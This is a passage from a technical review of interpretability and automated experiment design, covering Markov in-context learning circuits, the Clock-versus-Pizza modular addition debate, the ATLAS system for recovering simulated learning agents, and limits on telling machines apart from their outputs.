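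The strongest evidence that the network uses the task vector comes from swapping it. The researchers ran the network on a sequence from one chain but replaced the task vector with one from another chain's sequence. The network then applied the other chain's transition probabilities to the current state of the original sequence. The swap also worked with 64 and 128 training chains, where the reduced circuit on its own performed poorly and needed many more connections. The overall design thus seems to hold there, but the circuit diagram leaves out a good deal.

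### The same best predictions from either circuit

Gibson and colleagues showed that the averaging circuit is not necessarily for memorizing. They did not refute the related assumption that a network which predicts new chains as well as possible has an induction head.

Suppose the task vector has a separate entry for how often each pair of states occurred. After A B A B A, the entries for AB and BA are both 0.5 and the others are 0. A decoder could look up the best fit among chains it has memorized, or it could divide the share of AB by the combined share of AA and AB. The division gives 0.5/0.5 = 1 here and 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 after A A B B A, both the same as transition counting. A decoder that divides this way needs no memorized chains and works on new ones.

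With ten states there are 100 possible pairs, so the task vector needs about 100 numbers to hold all the shares. The researchers built a minimal network that could only average codes for pairs and decode the result, so it could not form an induction head. When the task vector had at least about 100 numbers and the network trained on very many different chains, its error on both old and new chains approached that of ideal transition counting. When it trained on few chains, it memorized them even if the task vector was that large.

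They found the same result in the full transformer after forcing its second attention layer to spread attention evenly, which disables an induction head. All four phases, including transition counting, appeared once the representation at each position had about 100 numbers.

Even the best possible predictions on new chains therefore don't show which of the two circuits a network has. New chains distinguish memorizing from generalizing very well, but both of these circuits generalize. If both counted transitions exactly, they would give the same output on every sequence.

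Real circuits are only approximate, so their errors might still differ, but inputs that look promising can fail to separate them here too. When the context grows from A B A B A to A B A B A B A B A, an ideal predictor that adds one to each count raises the probability that B comes next from 0.75 to 0.83. The minimal averaging circuit cannot make this adjustment, because the shares of the pairs are the same in both contexts. An idealized induction head without a start marker cannot make it either, because it also averages. The longer context would therefore reveal a departure from the ideal predictor, but not which circuit was responsible.

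The two mechanisms are easier to tell apart by looking inside the network. Second-layer attention is focused in an induction head and spread out in the averaging circuit. Making that attention uniform in a trained network should ruin its predictions if it uses an induction head, but hardly affect them if it uses the averaging circuit.

Knowing the architecture also helps. The standard network had only 64 numbers per position, too few to store all 100 shares separately, and it formed an induction head in its transition-counting phase. The forced-attention experiments show that training can find the averaging solution when the induction head is unavailable, but not how often a wide network would find it if both were possible.

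### Behaviour as a weighted mixture

Between phases, a network's predictions often fall between those of two predictors. Park and colleagues modeled the network's predictions as a weighted average of all four predictors, choosing the weights that best reproduced its probabilities on old chains. The fit was nearly perfect, and the same weights also predicted fairly well how the network would perform on new chains. Because a mixture can fit well merely by being flexible, the researchers added four arbitrary predictors, such as one that always predicts state 0, and found that these received almost no weight.

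Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tried to predict the weights as well. They used one memorizing and one generalizing Bayesian predictor, M and G, in three other tasks: guessing the contents of urns from the balls drawn so far, linear regression and classification. Their formula for the network's prediction is

w × M + (1 − w) × G, where w = 1/(1 + e^(−η)).

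The quantity η depends on the number of training steps t:

η = γt^(1−α)ΔL − ln 2 × (c_M^β − c_G^β).

ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's error is than the generalizing predictor's on the training tasks. The complexities c_M and c_G are the compressed sizes of the two predictors' code and data. Early in training, t is small, so the complexity penalty dominates and the simpler, generalizing predictor gets most of the weight. As t grows, the memorizing predictor's lower error counts for more, and the weight shifts to it. Adding training tasks increases the amount to memorize, which raises the penalty and delays the shift.

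Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only the three numbers α, β and γ for each task, yet the formula closely matched the networks' predictions at many stages of training, including under conditions left out of the fit. In linear regression, it explained 97% of the variation in those predictions on average. This is good evidence that the balance between error and complexity determines when a network's behaviour changes.

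The fit doesn't identify the networks' circuits, and the researchers obtained it without using the networks' weights. If M gives B a probability of 0.32, G gives it 0.50 and w is one half, the formula predicts 0.41. A network could reach 0.41 by averaging the answers of two circuits, or with a single circuit that produces an intermediate answer directly. The formula also doesn't imply that the network calculates w or measures complexity. If w is zero, even a perfect fit to G would not show whether an induction head or an averaging circuit produced the answer.

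Park and colleagues found some evidence inside the network for a real mixture. When they averaged the attention patterns from two neighbouring phases, the result closely resembled the pattern at the transition between them. They left open whether the transition-counting circuit still exists, unused, once the network relies on matching instead.

A fixed weight could also fail as a description of behaviour. In the Markov task, Park and colleagues found networks that, after training, shifted from matching to counting as the context grew longer. The formula from Wurgaft and colleagues lets w vary with training but not with context length. They also fitted it only to sequences from training tasks and have yet to test it on new tasks, where memorizing and generalizing disagree most.

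## Modular addition with the same answers and different confidence

The induction head and the averaging circuit can give the same probabilities on every sequence, but two proposed procedures for addition modulo 59 give the same answers with different logits (raw scores). Addition modulo 59 keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11 instead of 70. Clocks add hours modulo 12, which is why three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock.

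In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers on 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs of numbers. They compared two networks that both learned modular addition. The first had ordinary attention, so it could vary how much information it took from each number. The second had constant attention, which gives both numbers the same fixed weight. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the first network used Clock, a procedure Neel Nanda and others had already described, and that the second used a new procedure, which they named Pizza.

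### Adding angles or averaging points

Both procedures first place the numbers 0 to 58 around a circle. The angle between neighbours is w = 2π/59, or about 6.1 degrees, so the number a sits at the point (cos wa, sin wa).

Clock adds the angles of the two numbers. A network can do this with identities such as

cos(wa + wb) = cos wa × cos wb − sin wa × sin wb.

This requires multiplying a value from one number by a value from the other, which ordinary attention can do. The logit for a possible answer c is then

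cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is highest when c is the correct answer.

Pizza finds the midpoint between the two points, which is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The part in the outer brackets is a direction that depends only on the sum of the numbers. The factor in front depends on their difference and sets how far the midpoint is from the centre. All pairs with the same answer therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre. The network has to identify which of the 59 lines is closest to the midpoint. The region closest to each line is a pair of opposite pizza slices, hence the name.

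The direction of the midpoint is only half the angle that the network needs. The network can double it by using absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Absolute values are easy for the network's ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. The resulting logit is approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is Clock's logit multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the two numbers move apart on the circle.

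### Two sums with the same answer

The pairs (0, 0) and (44, 15) both sum to 0 modulo 59, but their differences are 0 and 29. The table gives the correct answer's logit and Pizza's lead, which is the gap between that logit and the next highest.

| Pair | Clock | Pizza | Pizza's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.0057 |
| (44, 15) | 1 | 0.03 | 0.00015 |

The numbers 44 and 15 are almost opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is only 0.027 from the centre, where the lines are close together. The line for the next answer is 0.0014 from the midpoint, compared with 0.053 at the edge of the circle.

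Pizza still chooses 0 for both pairs. Its extra factor multiplies all 59 logits equally, so it can't change which logit is highest unless the factor is zero. That never happens here because 59 is odd, so no two numbers are exactly opposite. The exact formulas therefore agree on all 3,481 sums, and a researcher who recorded only answers could not distinguish them. A real network calculates with small errors, though, which could easily erase a lead of 0.00015.

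An even modulus would separate the formulas by their answers. On a circle of 12 numbers, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre and Pizza gives every answer a logit of 0, while Clock still gives 8. But a network trained on sums modulo 12 might learn a different procedure, so its answers would be weak evidence about the networks trained on sums modulo 59.

### Several circles at once

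Trained networks use several circles, with the numbers in a different order on each, which makes errors less likely. On a circle of frequency k, each number is k steps further round than the one before. The three main circles in the constant-attention network had frequencies 17, 3 and 44. The table gives Pizza's extra factor on each circle, followed by the total logits if all the circles count equally.

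| Pair | Frequency 17 | Frequency 3 | Frequency 44 | Total for the correct answer | Highest total for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.00 | 1.94 |
| (44, 15) | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.91 | 0.70 |

The numbers 44 and 15 are still nearly opposite on the frequency-3 circle, but not on the other two. Pizza's lead for this pair is now about 0.2, so small errors no longer change the answer. With the same circles, Clock would give totals of 3.00 and 1.94 for both pairs. The procedures now differ only in graded outputs, such as the logits.

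The constant-attention network also had three weaker circles, each with twice the frequency of a main circle. Points that are nearly opposite on a main circle are close together on the circle with twice its frequency, so the extra circle works best where the main one works worst. Zhong and colleagues found that the extra circles mattered little by the end of training, when removing them lowered accuracy from 100% to 99.7%.

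### Two measures of the difference

Zhong and colleagues measured the predicted contrast with a quantity called distance irrelevance. They took the logit of the correct answer for every input pair (a, b) and grouped the pairs by their difference, a − b. They then calculated the standard deviation within each group, averaged these, and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. The result is 0 if the difference alone determines the logit, and close to 1 if the difference hardly matters.

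The network represents each of the two numbers it adds as a list of values. For their other measure, gradient symmetry, the researchers calculated which small change to each list would raise a given logit fastest, and compared the directions of the two changes. Pizza uses only the average of the two lists, so the directions should be identical.

| | Constant attention ("Pizza") | Ordinary attention ("Clock") | What the researcher needs |
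|---|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 | the logits |
| Gradient symmetry | 99.37% | 33.36% | the network's internals |

Distance irrelevance can be computed from the network's outputs alone, as long as they include the logits and not just the answer. Computing gradient symmetry requires access to the weights and the internal representation of each number. Gradient symmetry is also a less independent test, because constant attention adds the two numbers' representations together almost by design.

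The figures for the constant-attention network are close to what Pizza predicts, but those for the other network fit Clock less well. With exact Clock, the gradient symmetry for a pair on one circle is cos(w(a − b)), which averages to zero over all pairs, so 33% is too high. Exact Clock also gives the correct answer the same logit for every pair, so distance irrelevance would be zero divided by zero. The measured value of 0.85 means that the logits do vary, mostly for reasons other than a − b, though a − b could still account for up to 28% of their variance (1 − 0.85²).

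The logit of the correct answer is also an imperfect measure of confidence, because it can change while the probabilities stay the same. This happens if a network adds the same number to all 59 logits for one pair. Comparing the correct logit's lead over the other logits would be safer.

Zhong and colleagues also trained many networks with settings between constant and ordinary attention. As the setting moved toward ordinary attention, the measures shifted from Pizza-like to Clock-like values, and in wider networks this shift happened closer to ordinary attention. But one very wide network with ordinary attention scored 0.156 and 0.995, both Pizza-like values, so the type of attention influences the result but doesn't determine it. A Pizza-like pattern also appeared early in the training of an ordinary-attention network and gradually faded, as one might expect if Pizza and Clock networks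 differed by degree.

### Keeping one circle

The intact networks combine several circles, so the weakness of any one circle is hard to see in the answers. Zhong and colleagues therefore kept only one circle at a time in the number representations and removed everything else. This is a causal intervention because it changes the network's internals instead of its input.

With one circle, the constant-attention network got 32.8% of the sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as Pizza predicts. With three circles, it got 91.4% right. The ordinary-attention network got every sum right with three circles, and with one circle its accuracy did not depend on a − b.

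With the intervention, a difference in logits showed up as wrong answers. The intervention also allowed a direct test of the formulas on all 59 logits for every pair. On each isolated circle of the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained more than 99% of the variance in the logits, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

The Clock and Pizza formulas share a factor, so the 75% is not a sign that the network partly used Clock. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026) calculated that Clock's terms explain 81% of the variance in logits made with the exact Pizza formula. A researcher who tested only the Clock formula could have taken such a fit as good support for it.

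The evidence that the ordinary-attention network used Clock was less direct. The network lacked the strong signs of Pizza and resembled one that Nanda and others had already analysed. However, *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that the earlier analysis did not explain how the ReLU layer produces logits of the form Clock requires. With one circle isolated, the ordinary-attention network's logits also varied with a + b, which the Clock formula does not predict. Zhong and colleagues suggested that the network carried out Clock's last step imperfectly.

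### The same disc in both networks

Zhong and colleagues' result became a prominent counterexample to the universality hypothesis, the idea that similar networks trained on similar data develop similar mechanisms. In May 2025, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that all these networks follow one general strategy.

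The strategy resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which finds a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. On each circle in the networks, a group of neighbouring answers ranks high, but only the correct answer ranks high on all the circles. McCracken and colleagues found that the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus for both types of attention.

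This claim is compatible with Clock and Pizza being different procedures. McCracken and colleagues compare the shared strategy to a standard search algorithm that programmers can implement in several ways, and they accept that the circuits may differ in detail. So two networks can use the same algorithm at one level of description and different ones at a finer level.

*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, December 2025), by an overlapping group, challenged the finer distinction too. The group downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had used as examples, grouped the neurons by frequency, and examined the input to each neuron's ReLU for all 3,481 pairs. They considered three arrangements of these inputs.

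| Arrangement | How the network combines the two points | Dimensions needed | Do the neurons respond less when a and b are far apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle (Clock) | adds their angles | 2 | no |
| Disc (Pizza) | adds the points themselves | 2 | yes |
| Torus | keeps both points separate | 4 | hardly |

A torus is the surface of a ring doughnut. Any position on it is fixed by two angles, one for each number.

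In both networks, the pairs filled a disc, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation. If the networks had added the angles, the pairs would have lain on the disc's rim. The neurons in both networks responded most strongly when a was close to b and less strongly as the numbers moved apart. The supposed Clock network therefore also depended on a − b, and Zhong and colleagues had treated that dependence as the mark of Pizza.

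The researchers then trained 703 networks of each of four designs and recorded the pair that each neuron responded to most strongly. With both kinds of attention, these pairs were mostly at or near a = b. The distributions of pairs for the two attention designs were about 0.03 apart on a statistical measure of distance, where 0 means identical. Each was between 0.17 and 0.20 from the distribution for a torus-forming design that joins the two representations end to end instead of adding them.

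Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training. They offer a proof that the circle cannot occur if each neuron's input has the form

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where φ and ψ are fixed shifts. If the shifts are equal for every neuron, the arrangement is a disc. If they vary independently, it is a torus.

### How much the networks still differ

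A neuron of the assumed form adds one contribution from a to a separate one from b. No such sum can produce a quantity such as cos(w(a + b)), which Clock requires. The case against Clock is therefore only as strong as the evidence that real neurons have this form.

That evidence is strong but not perfect. McCracken and colleagues had found that the formula fits most first-layer neurons well across many training settings and widths. But Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also report a few neurons in ordinary-attention networks that respond to a + b, and they describe attention as a weak source of the multiplication that Clock needs. So these networks seem to contain a small Clock-like component, but most of their neurons do not work that way.

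Networks with the same disc can also produce different logits. The two example networks still score 0.17 and 0.85 on distance irrelevance, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest two causes for this gap. A network may have frequencies that compensate well for each other's weak pairs, and some of its neurons may respond most strongly to pairs away from a = b. Either would weaken the effect of a − b on the logits, even in a network that doesn't use Clock.

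Across the newly trained networks, the scores of the two attention designs overlap, so neither measure always identifies the design. But on the distance measure described above, the two groups were 0.21 apart in distance irrelevance and 0.77 apart in gradient symmetry. The answer to the title's question, whether there are two stories or one, therefore depends partly on how large a difference should count. There is good evidence against two cleanly separate procedures, but the networks do differ in how they treat their inputs.

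### Choosing from the wrong list

The comparison of logits worked as a test of the Pizza formula. It correctly showed that one network's outputs depended strongly on a − b and the other's much less. The mistake was to treat weak dependence on a − b as evidence for Clock because Clock was the only named alternative. If the later analysis is right, the ordinary-attention network was a third case, a disc whose effect on the logits is partly hidden.

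More pairs of the same kind would have measured the weak dependence more precisely, but they would not have corrected the mistake of inferring "Clock" from "not a typical Pizza". That inference is unsafe when the network might use an algorithm that is not among the hypotheses. The warning signs were results that neither formula predicted, such as the 33% gradient symmetry and the logits that varied with a + b.

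Zhong and colleagues did not claim their list was complete. Only 34% of their one-layer networks had clearly circular representations, and they set the rest aside for the main comparison. They also trained a network that joined the two representations end to end. It had high distance irrelevance, but the pattern of its logits was similar, though not identical, to Clock's, and they left it for later study. McCracken and colleagues have since argued that the non-circular pictures came from plotting two different frequencies against each other, so those networks may have been less unusual than they looked.

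Some recent work still treats the choice as one between Clock and Pizza. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of modular multiplication, describes them as distinct algorithms, though it also cites the work that unifies them. Sager and colleagues measured distance irrelevance in networks trained in many different ways on addition modulo 31. Every value was between 0.976 and 0.990, far above the 0.6 cut-off below which they count a network as Pizza. This is strong evidence against Pizza, but it cannot establish that the networks use Clock, because a torus would also give high values. Their networks receive the two numbers joined end to end, much like the networks in which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a torus.

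### Evidence in the wrong answers

Distance irrelevance uses only the correct answer's logit, one of 59 for each pair, so it can miss Pizza if a network has enough circles. There are 29 distinct frequencies modulo 59. With all of them at equal strength, Pizza's total for the correct answer is 29 for the 59 pairs in which a = b and about 18.3 for every other pair, so among those other pairs the correct logit doesn't depend on a − b.

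The other logits can still reveal the procedure. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed two-layer networks that add the two representations, as Pizza does. They proved that when such a network uses all frequencies evenly, it also raises the logits of two wrong answers, 2a and 2b. For the sum 3 + 10, the logit for 13 would be highest, and those for 6 and 20 would be about half as far above the rest. Clock with all frequencies would give every wrong answer the same logit.

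The proof applies to networks that square their inputs, whereas real ones use ReLU. A network trained with ReLU kept perfect accuracy when the researchers replaced ReLU with squaring, so the simplification seems reasonable for that network. The predicted peaks provide a more specific test than whether distance irrelevance is low or high, because they identify which wrong answers should score well. A network with only three or four frequencies would have different high-scoring wrong answers, so a researcher would have to measure its frequencies and then calculate the pattern each procedure predicts.

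## Recovering a known learning agent from its choices alone

In the modular addition work, Clock was accepted partly because it was the only named alternative to Pizza. A program called ATLAS (Active Theory Learning for Automated Science) fits new hypotheses to the data after every experiment instead of choosing from a fixed list. In *ATLAS*, Éltető, Stachenfeld and colleagues (2026) tested the program on simulated agents whose internal procedures they had written themselves, so they could check whether it had found the right procedure or only one that predicted the same choices.

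### Two agents and a table of rewards

In each experiment, an agent repeatedly chooses between two options, A and B. After each choice, it receives a reward of 1 or 0 for the option it chose and no information about the other. Psychologists use tasks like this to study how people and animals learn from reward. The experimenter controls only the reward schedule, a table that sets the reward for each option on every trial.

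The first hidden agent uses Q-learning. It keeps a value for each option, and after a choice it replaces the chosen option's value with 0.9 times the old value plus 0.1 times the reward. The 0.1 is its learning rate. It then chooses A with probability

1/(1 + e^(−5(Q_A − Q_B))),

where Q_A and Q_B are the two values.

The second agent is a leaky actor-critic. Its critic keeps a running average of recent rewards, and its actor keeps a preference for each option. A reward above the average strengthens the preference for the chosen option and weakens the other, and a reward below the average does the opposite. Both preferences also leak, shrinking by 5% on every trial.

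The table gives each agent's probability of choosing A again after a run of rewarded choices of A, if all its internal quantities start at zero.

| Rewarded choices of A in a row | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 62% | 89% | 96% | 99% |
| Leaky actor-critic | 73% | 82% | 79% | 70% |

The Q-learner's value for A keeps climbing towards 1. In the actor-critic, the average reward also climbs towards 1, so further rewards hardly exceed it and the preference for A fades. A researcher who was already considering both agents could separate them with one long run of rewards, but ATLAS starts without either as a candidate.

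### Sparse networks as hypotheses

The hypotheses in ATLAS are small networks called disentangled recurrent neural networks, or DisRNNs. A DisRNN carries a few internal variables from trial to trial, updates them from the last choice and reward, and uses them to predict the next choice. Training adds noise to the connections and penalizes the network for the information it sends through them, so a connection stays open only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

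The open connections form a graph of which quantities affect which. For the Q-learner, the correct graph has two internal variables, one value per option. The last choice and reward affect both values, both values affect the next choice, and neither value affects the other. The actor-critic's graph also has two internal variables, but only the reward affects the critic. The critic, the reward and the last choice all affect the actor, which determines the next choice. One actor variable is enough because, with two options, the two preferences are always equal and opposite.

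ATLAS works in cycles:

1. It trains 128 networks on the data so far, using 32 strengths of the penalty and four random starts for each. The first data come from two random schedules.
2. It picks a few networks to serve as rival hypotheses (two, in the published examples), favouring those that predict held-out experiments well.
3. It searches for a reward schedule on which these networks would make different choices.
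4. It runs that schedule once on the hidden agent and adds the agent's choices to the data.
5. It trains a new set of networks from scratch and repeats the process.

In step 2, a network's probability of being selected is proportional to 1 + e^((L − 0.5)/0.01), where L measures how probable the agent's held-out choices were under the network and 0.5 is chance level. Networks with L of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.60 get weights of 2, about 8 and about 22,000. Selection is nearly even early on, when every network is close to chance level, but later the best networks are selected most of the time.

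### Scoring and improving a schedule

To score a schedule, ATLAS simulates many sequences of choices from network i and calculates their average log probability under network i, written ℓᵢᵢ, and under a rival network j, written ℓᵢⱼ. The score is the average of

ℓᵢᵢ − ℓᵢⱼ

over all ordered pairs of different networks. It is high when each network explains its own simulated choices much better than the others do.

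Suppose a schedule has a single choice, and one network gives A a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.5. Choices simulated from the first network have an average log probability of −0.33 under the first and −0.69 under the second, a difference of 0.37. Choices simulated from the second have an average log probability that is 0.51 higher under the second than under the first. The score is the average of the two differences, 0.44. It would be 0 if both networks gave A a probability of 0.9, and 1.76 if one gave it 0.9 and the other 0.1.

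The score is proportional to Box and Hill's criterion with equal weight on every model, although Éltető and colleagues present it as an approximation to expected information gain. Unlike expected information gain, the score has no upper limit, so with more than two networks, one pair that is already easy to separate could dominate the choice of schedule.

The search begins with a random table of ones and zeros. The program goes through the entries in random order, flips each one, and keeps the flip only if the score rises. It stops after a full pass with no improvement. Because this search can get stuck at a mediocre schedule, the program runs it from 128 random starts. Some of the resulting schedules may have scored well only through lucky simulated choices, so the program scores all 128 again on fresh simulations and uses the best one.

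### A fast learner and a slow one

Éltető and colleagues first tried the search on its own, with two Q-learners that differed only in their learning rates, 0.2 and 0.05. In the best schedule, only the first option gives rewards, then both do, then only the second, then both again, and finally only the first.

The blocks change at about the time the two agents' choice probabilities have become similar. If these agents otherwise resembled the Q-learner described earlier, then after five rewarded choices of A in a row they would choose A again with probabilities of 97% and 76%. After 40, the probabilities would be 99.3% and 98.7%, so more rewards for A would barely help tell the agents apart. Moving the rewards to B makes both agents relearn, at different speeds.

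One trial breaks the pattern by withholding a reward within a block. A missing reward cuts the chosen option's value by 20% in the fast learner and by 5% in the slow one. The omission must have raised the score, because otherwise the search would have flipped that entry back. In all ten repeats of the search, the best schedule had the same blocks, this omission and other exceptions to the pattern. Someone designing the blocks by hand would probably have left out these exceptions.

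For other pairs of learning rates, the search produced the same design stretched or compressed in time, with quicker changes for faster learners.

### What ATLAS recovered in 100 experiments

The researchers ran ATLAS eight times on each hidden agent, with 100 cycles per run. They compared it with random schedules, in which each entry was 1 with probability 0.5, and with "expert-designed" schedules. The table shows how many experiments it took for every run to recover the correct graph.

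| Hidden agent | ATLAS | Random schedules | Expert-designed schedules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Leaky actor-critic | 100 | 1,000 | never |

The recovered models also predicted the agents' choices well on 1,296 new experiments, and models from 100 ATLAS schedules did nearly as well as models from 1,000 random ones. A third measure tested how well the agent and the model could simulate each other, using networks trained to translate between their internal states. For the Q-learner, 100 ATLAS schedules did as well on this measure as 500 random ones. Overall, ATLAS needed five to ten times fewer experiments than random schedules.

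The expert-designed schedules came from a standard generator in which each option's chance of reward drifts at random. No expert designed schedules for these two agents, so the comparison with experts is less impressive than it sounds. ATLAS was roughly level with the generator in prediction and simulation on the Q-learner, and its clearest advantage was on the actor-critic. But the 1,296 test experiments also used drifting rewards, which should, if anything, have favoured the expert-designed schedules on the prediction measure.

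ATLAS used only the agents' choices, but the researchers needed the agents' equations to know that the graphs were correct. With an unknown agent, they could have checked only the predictions.

### Conditions for the recovery

Several features of the test made recovery easier. The agents were programs with fixed settings, so they didn't get tired or change strategy over 100 experiments. Each had only two internal variables. The sparse networks could also express both agents, which the researchers had good reason to expect because earlier work had used the same two agents to test DisRNNs.

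Even under these conditions, the choices alone could not have singled out the correct graph. The Q-learner could store the sum and difference of its two values instead of the values themselves, and still make the same choices with the same probabilities under every schedule. But to update the difference after choosing A, it would need the old value of A, which is (sum + difference)/2. Each stored variable would therefore affect the other, adding connections that the original graph lacks. ATLAS finds the original because the penalty favours networks with fewer connections. The same penalty could lead to the wrong graph for an agent that really did store sums and differences.

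Sparsity mattered much less for choosing the schedules. In another test, Éltető and colleagues designed the experiments with ordinary recurrent networks, which have no such penalty, and fitted sparse networks only to the resulting data. The recovered models were almost as good, though they predicted slightly less well. So rough hypotheses can be enough to find informative inputs, even if a researcher needs more structured ones to interpret the results.

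### When random experiments work better

Guided experiments can do worse than random ones if none of the candidate models is right. In *An Evaluation of Experimental Sampling Strategies for Autonomous Empirical Research*, Musslick, Hewson and colleagues (2023) simulated four agents based on well-known models of human cognition. They described each agent with logistic regression, a simple statistical formula that could reproduce the agent's basic effects but not its procedure. After ten initial observations, a program ran 50 rounds, each time choosing ten new experimental conditions and then refitting the formula.

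One strategy, model comparison, chose the conditions on which two versions of the formula disagreed most. Another, falsification, chose those with the largest predicted error for the formula. The table gives the final mean squared error over all possible conditions.

| Simulated agent | Random | Model comparison | Falsification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting objects into categories | 0.074 | 0.103 | 0.093 |
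| Choosing between gambles | 0.395 | 0.400 | 0.386 |
| Naming ink colours (the Stroop task) | 0.231 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Switching between tasks | 0.047 | 0.064 | 0.057 |

Model comparison was significantly worse than random choice for all four agents. Falsification was better than random choice for the gambling agent and worse for the other three. On task switching, the errors of both model comparison and falsification grew as data accumulated.

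Musslick and colleagues attribute these results to the guided strategies repeatedly sampling similar conditions. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because another strategy, which chose conditions where the formula was least confident, collected responses that varied just as little but was significantly worse than random choice only on the Stroop task. The researchers also cite a correlation of 0.51 between the final error and the variance of the responses. But this means that more varied responses went with larger errors, which is the opposite of what their explanation implies. The positive correlation may come from pooling all four agents, since the gambles had both the largest errors and the most varied responses.

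Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, explain why a wrong model can mislead an experimenter twice, first in choosing the data and then in interpreting them. Suppose the true response to an input x between 0 and 1 is x², but every candidate model is a straight line, y = ax. Lines with different slopes differ most at x = 1, so an experimenter who chooses inputs where the candidates differ most tests only there, always observes 1, and concludes that a is 1. Random inputs would lead to a slope of about 0.75. Over the whole range, the line with slope 1 has a mean squared error of 0.033, compared with 0.0125 for the line with slope 0.75. More data at x = 1 would not help, and because the line fits every observation perfectly, the experimenter has no sign that the model is wrong.

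Tang and colleagues divide such an error into three parts. In this example, 0.0125 is the error of the best available line, and 0.0208 comes from choosing a different line. The third part measures whether the two deviations reinforce or offset each other. It is zero here but can raise or lower the error in more complicated models. To reduce the error, they propose choosing inputs that are informative but also resemble those the model will later make predictions for. In their experiments, this worked better than choosing inputs only for being informative.

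ATLAS avoided the problem because it could change the structure of its hypotheses as well as their coefficients, and because the right structure was among those it could find. It might fail in the same way on an agent that no small, sparse network can describe. The researchers can't tell from their evidence, since both of their agents were within the model class. Keeping some random schedules in the data would be a modest precaution, since random interventions exposed many of the false guarantees in the work of Khanzadeh and colleagues.

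### Wrong forecasts with the right hypothesis on the list

A hypothesis can be on the list but have inaccurate predictions. Guo (2026) studied this case in *MECHVAR* for automated machine-learning research, in which a program must choose the next experiment itself. Each simulated problem had five candidate mechanisms, one of them true, and ten possible tests, of which the program could run four. Guo's rule picks the test whose predicted results have the largest variance across mechanisms, with each mechanism weighted by its current probability. If the noise is the same for every mechanism and test, this rule is again equivalent to Box and Hill's criterion.

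With accurate predictions, the rule identified the true mechanism every time, and random tests did so 96% of the time. With the largest prediction errors that Guo tried, the rule's success rate fell to 65% and that of random tests to 50%. The rule therefore still did better than random tests when the predictions were poor, provided that the true mechanism was among the candidates. Musslick and colleagues had tested the harder case, in which the candidates did not include the true mechanism.

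Guo also compared selection rules on classifiers of handwritten digits with planted shortcuts. There were six possible mechanisms, and the tests included removing or scrambling a shortcut. The table shows how often the program identified the mechanism.

| Rule for choosing the test | After one test | After two tests |
|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain | 93% | 100% |
| Variance of the predictions | 89% | 100% |
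| Random | 83% | 95% |
| Highest expected accuracy | 62% | 91% |

The last rule, which chooses the experiment in which the classifier should score best, identified the mechanism less often than random choice did. An automated researcher that pursues good benchmark scores may therefore be bad at finding out why a method works. However, the digits test was easy because the program already had the typical results of each mechanism from earlier classifiers.

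### A similar loop with people

In *AUTO-PSYCH*, Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) ran such a loop on human participants. People saw two sequences of coin flips and chose the one that looked more random. AI agents wrote candidate theories as short programs, selected pairs of sequences by expected information gain, recruited participants online and revised the theories. In simulations, the system's predictions came close to those of a known model that the researchers had left off its starting list. They measured success only by predictions, which is a weaker test than recovering the correct graph.

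They then ran the whole process three times with people, each time with three rounds of 40 participants. All three runs started from the same four theories but ended with different ones. Under the winning theories from the first two runs, people compare a sequence with a mental prototype of randomness. Under the winner from the third, they use Bayesian inference to judge whether a fair coin produced the sequence. Yet the winning models made similar predictions, with a typical difference of at most about 9 percentage points between any two.

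On the pooled data of about 11,000 choices, however, the best prototype model explained 66% of the variation between pairs of sequences and the Bayesian model explained 59%, with a noise ceiling of 80%. Prystawski and colleagues suggest that future experiments may separate the candidates further. None of their runs had selected sequences to do this, because each run's list lacked the winners of the other two runs.

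## Networks that no input can tell apart

Better-chosen coin sequences might still distinguish between the theories that won the three AUTO-PSYCH runs. But if two hypotheses predict the same output for every input, no choice of inputs can separate them, so researchers have to measure or change something inside the system. Mathematicians have worked out where this limit lies for some simple kinds of system, and it depends on what the experimenter already knows.

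### Finite tests for finite machines

In 1956 Edward Moore studied machines with a finite number of internal states. Each state has an output, and each input moves the machine to another state. *quantum automata* describes a Moore experiment as feeding a finite sequence of inputs to a copy of the machine and watching the outputs to try to work out which state it started in. The same kind of experiment can tell two machines apart.

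Suppose a button controls a light. One machine has three states and lights up on every third press, and another has four states and lights up on every fourth. If both start with the light on, they go dark for two presses, and on the third press only the three-state machine lights up. A machine with six states, lit in the first and the fourth, also lights up on every third press. It has twice as many states as the three-state machine, but no number of presses can distinguish the two.

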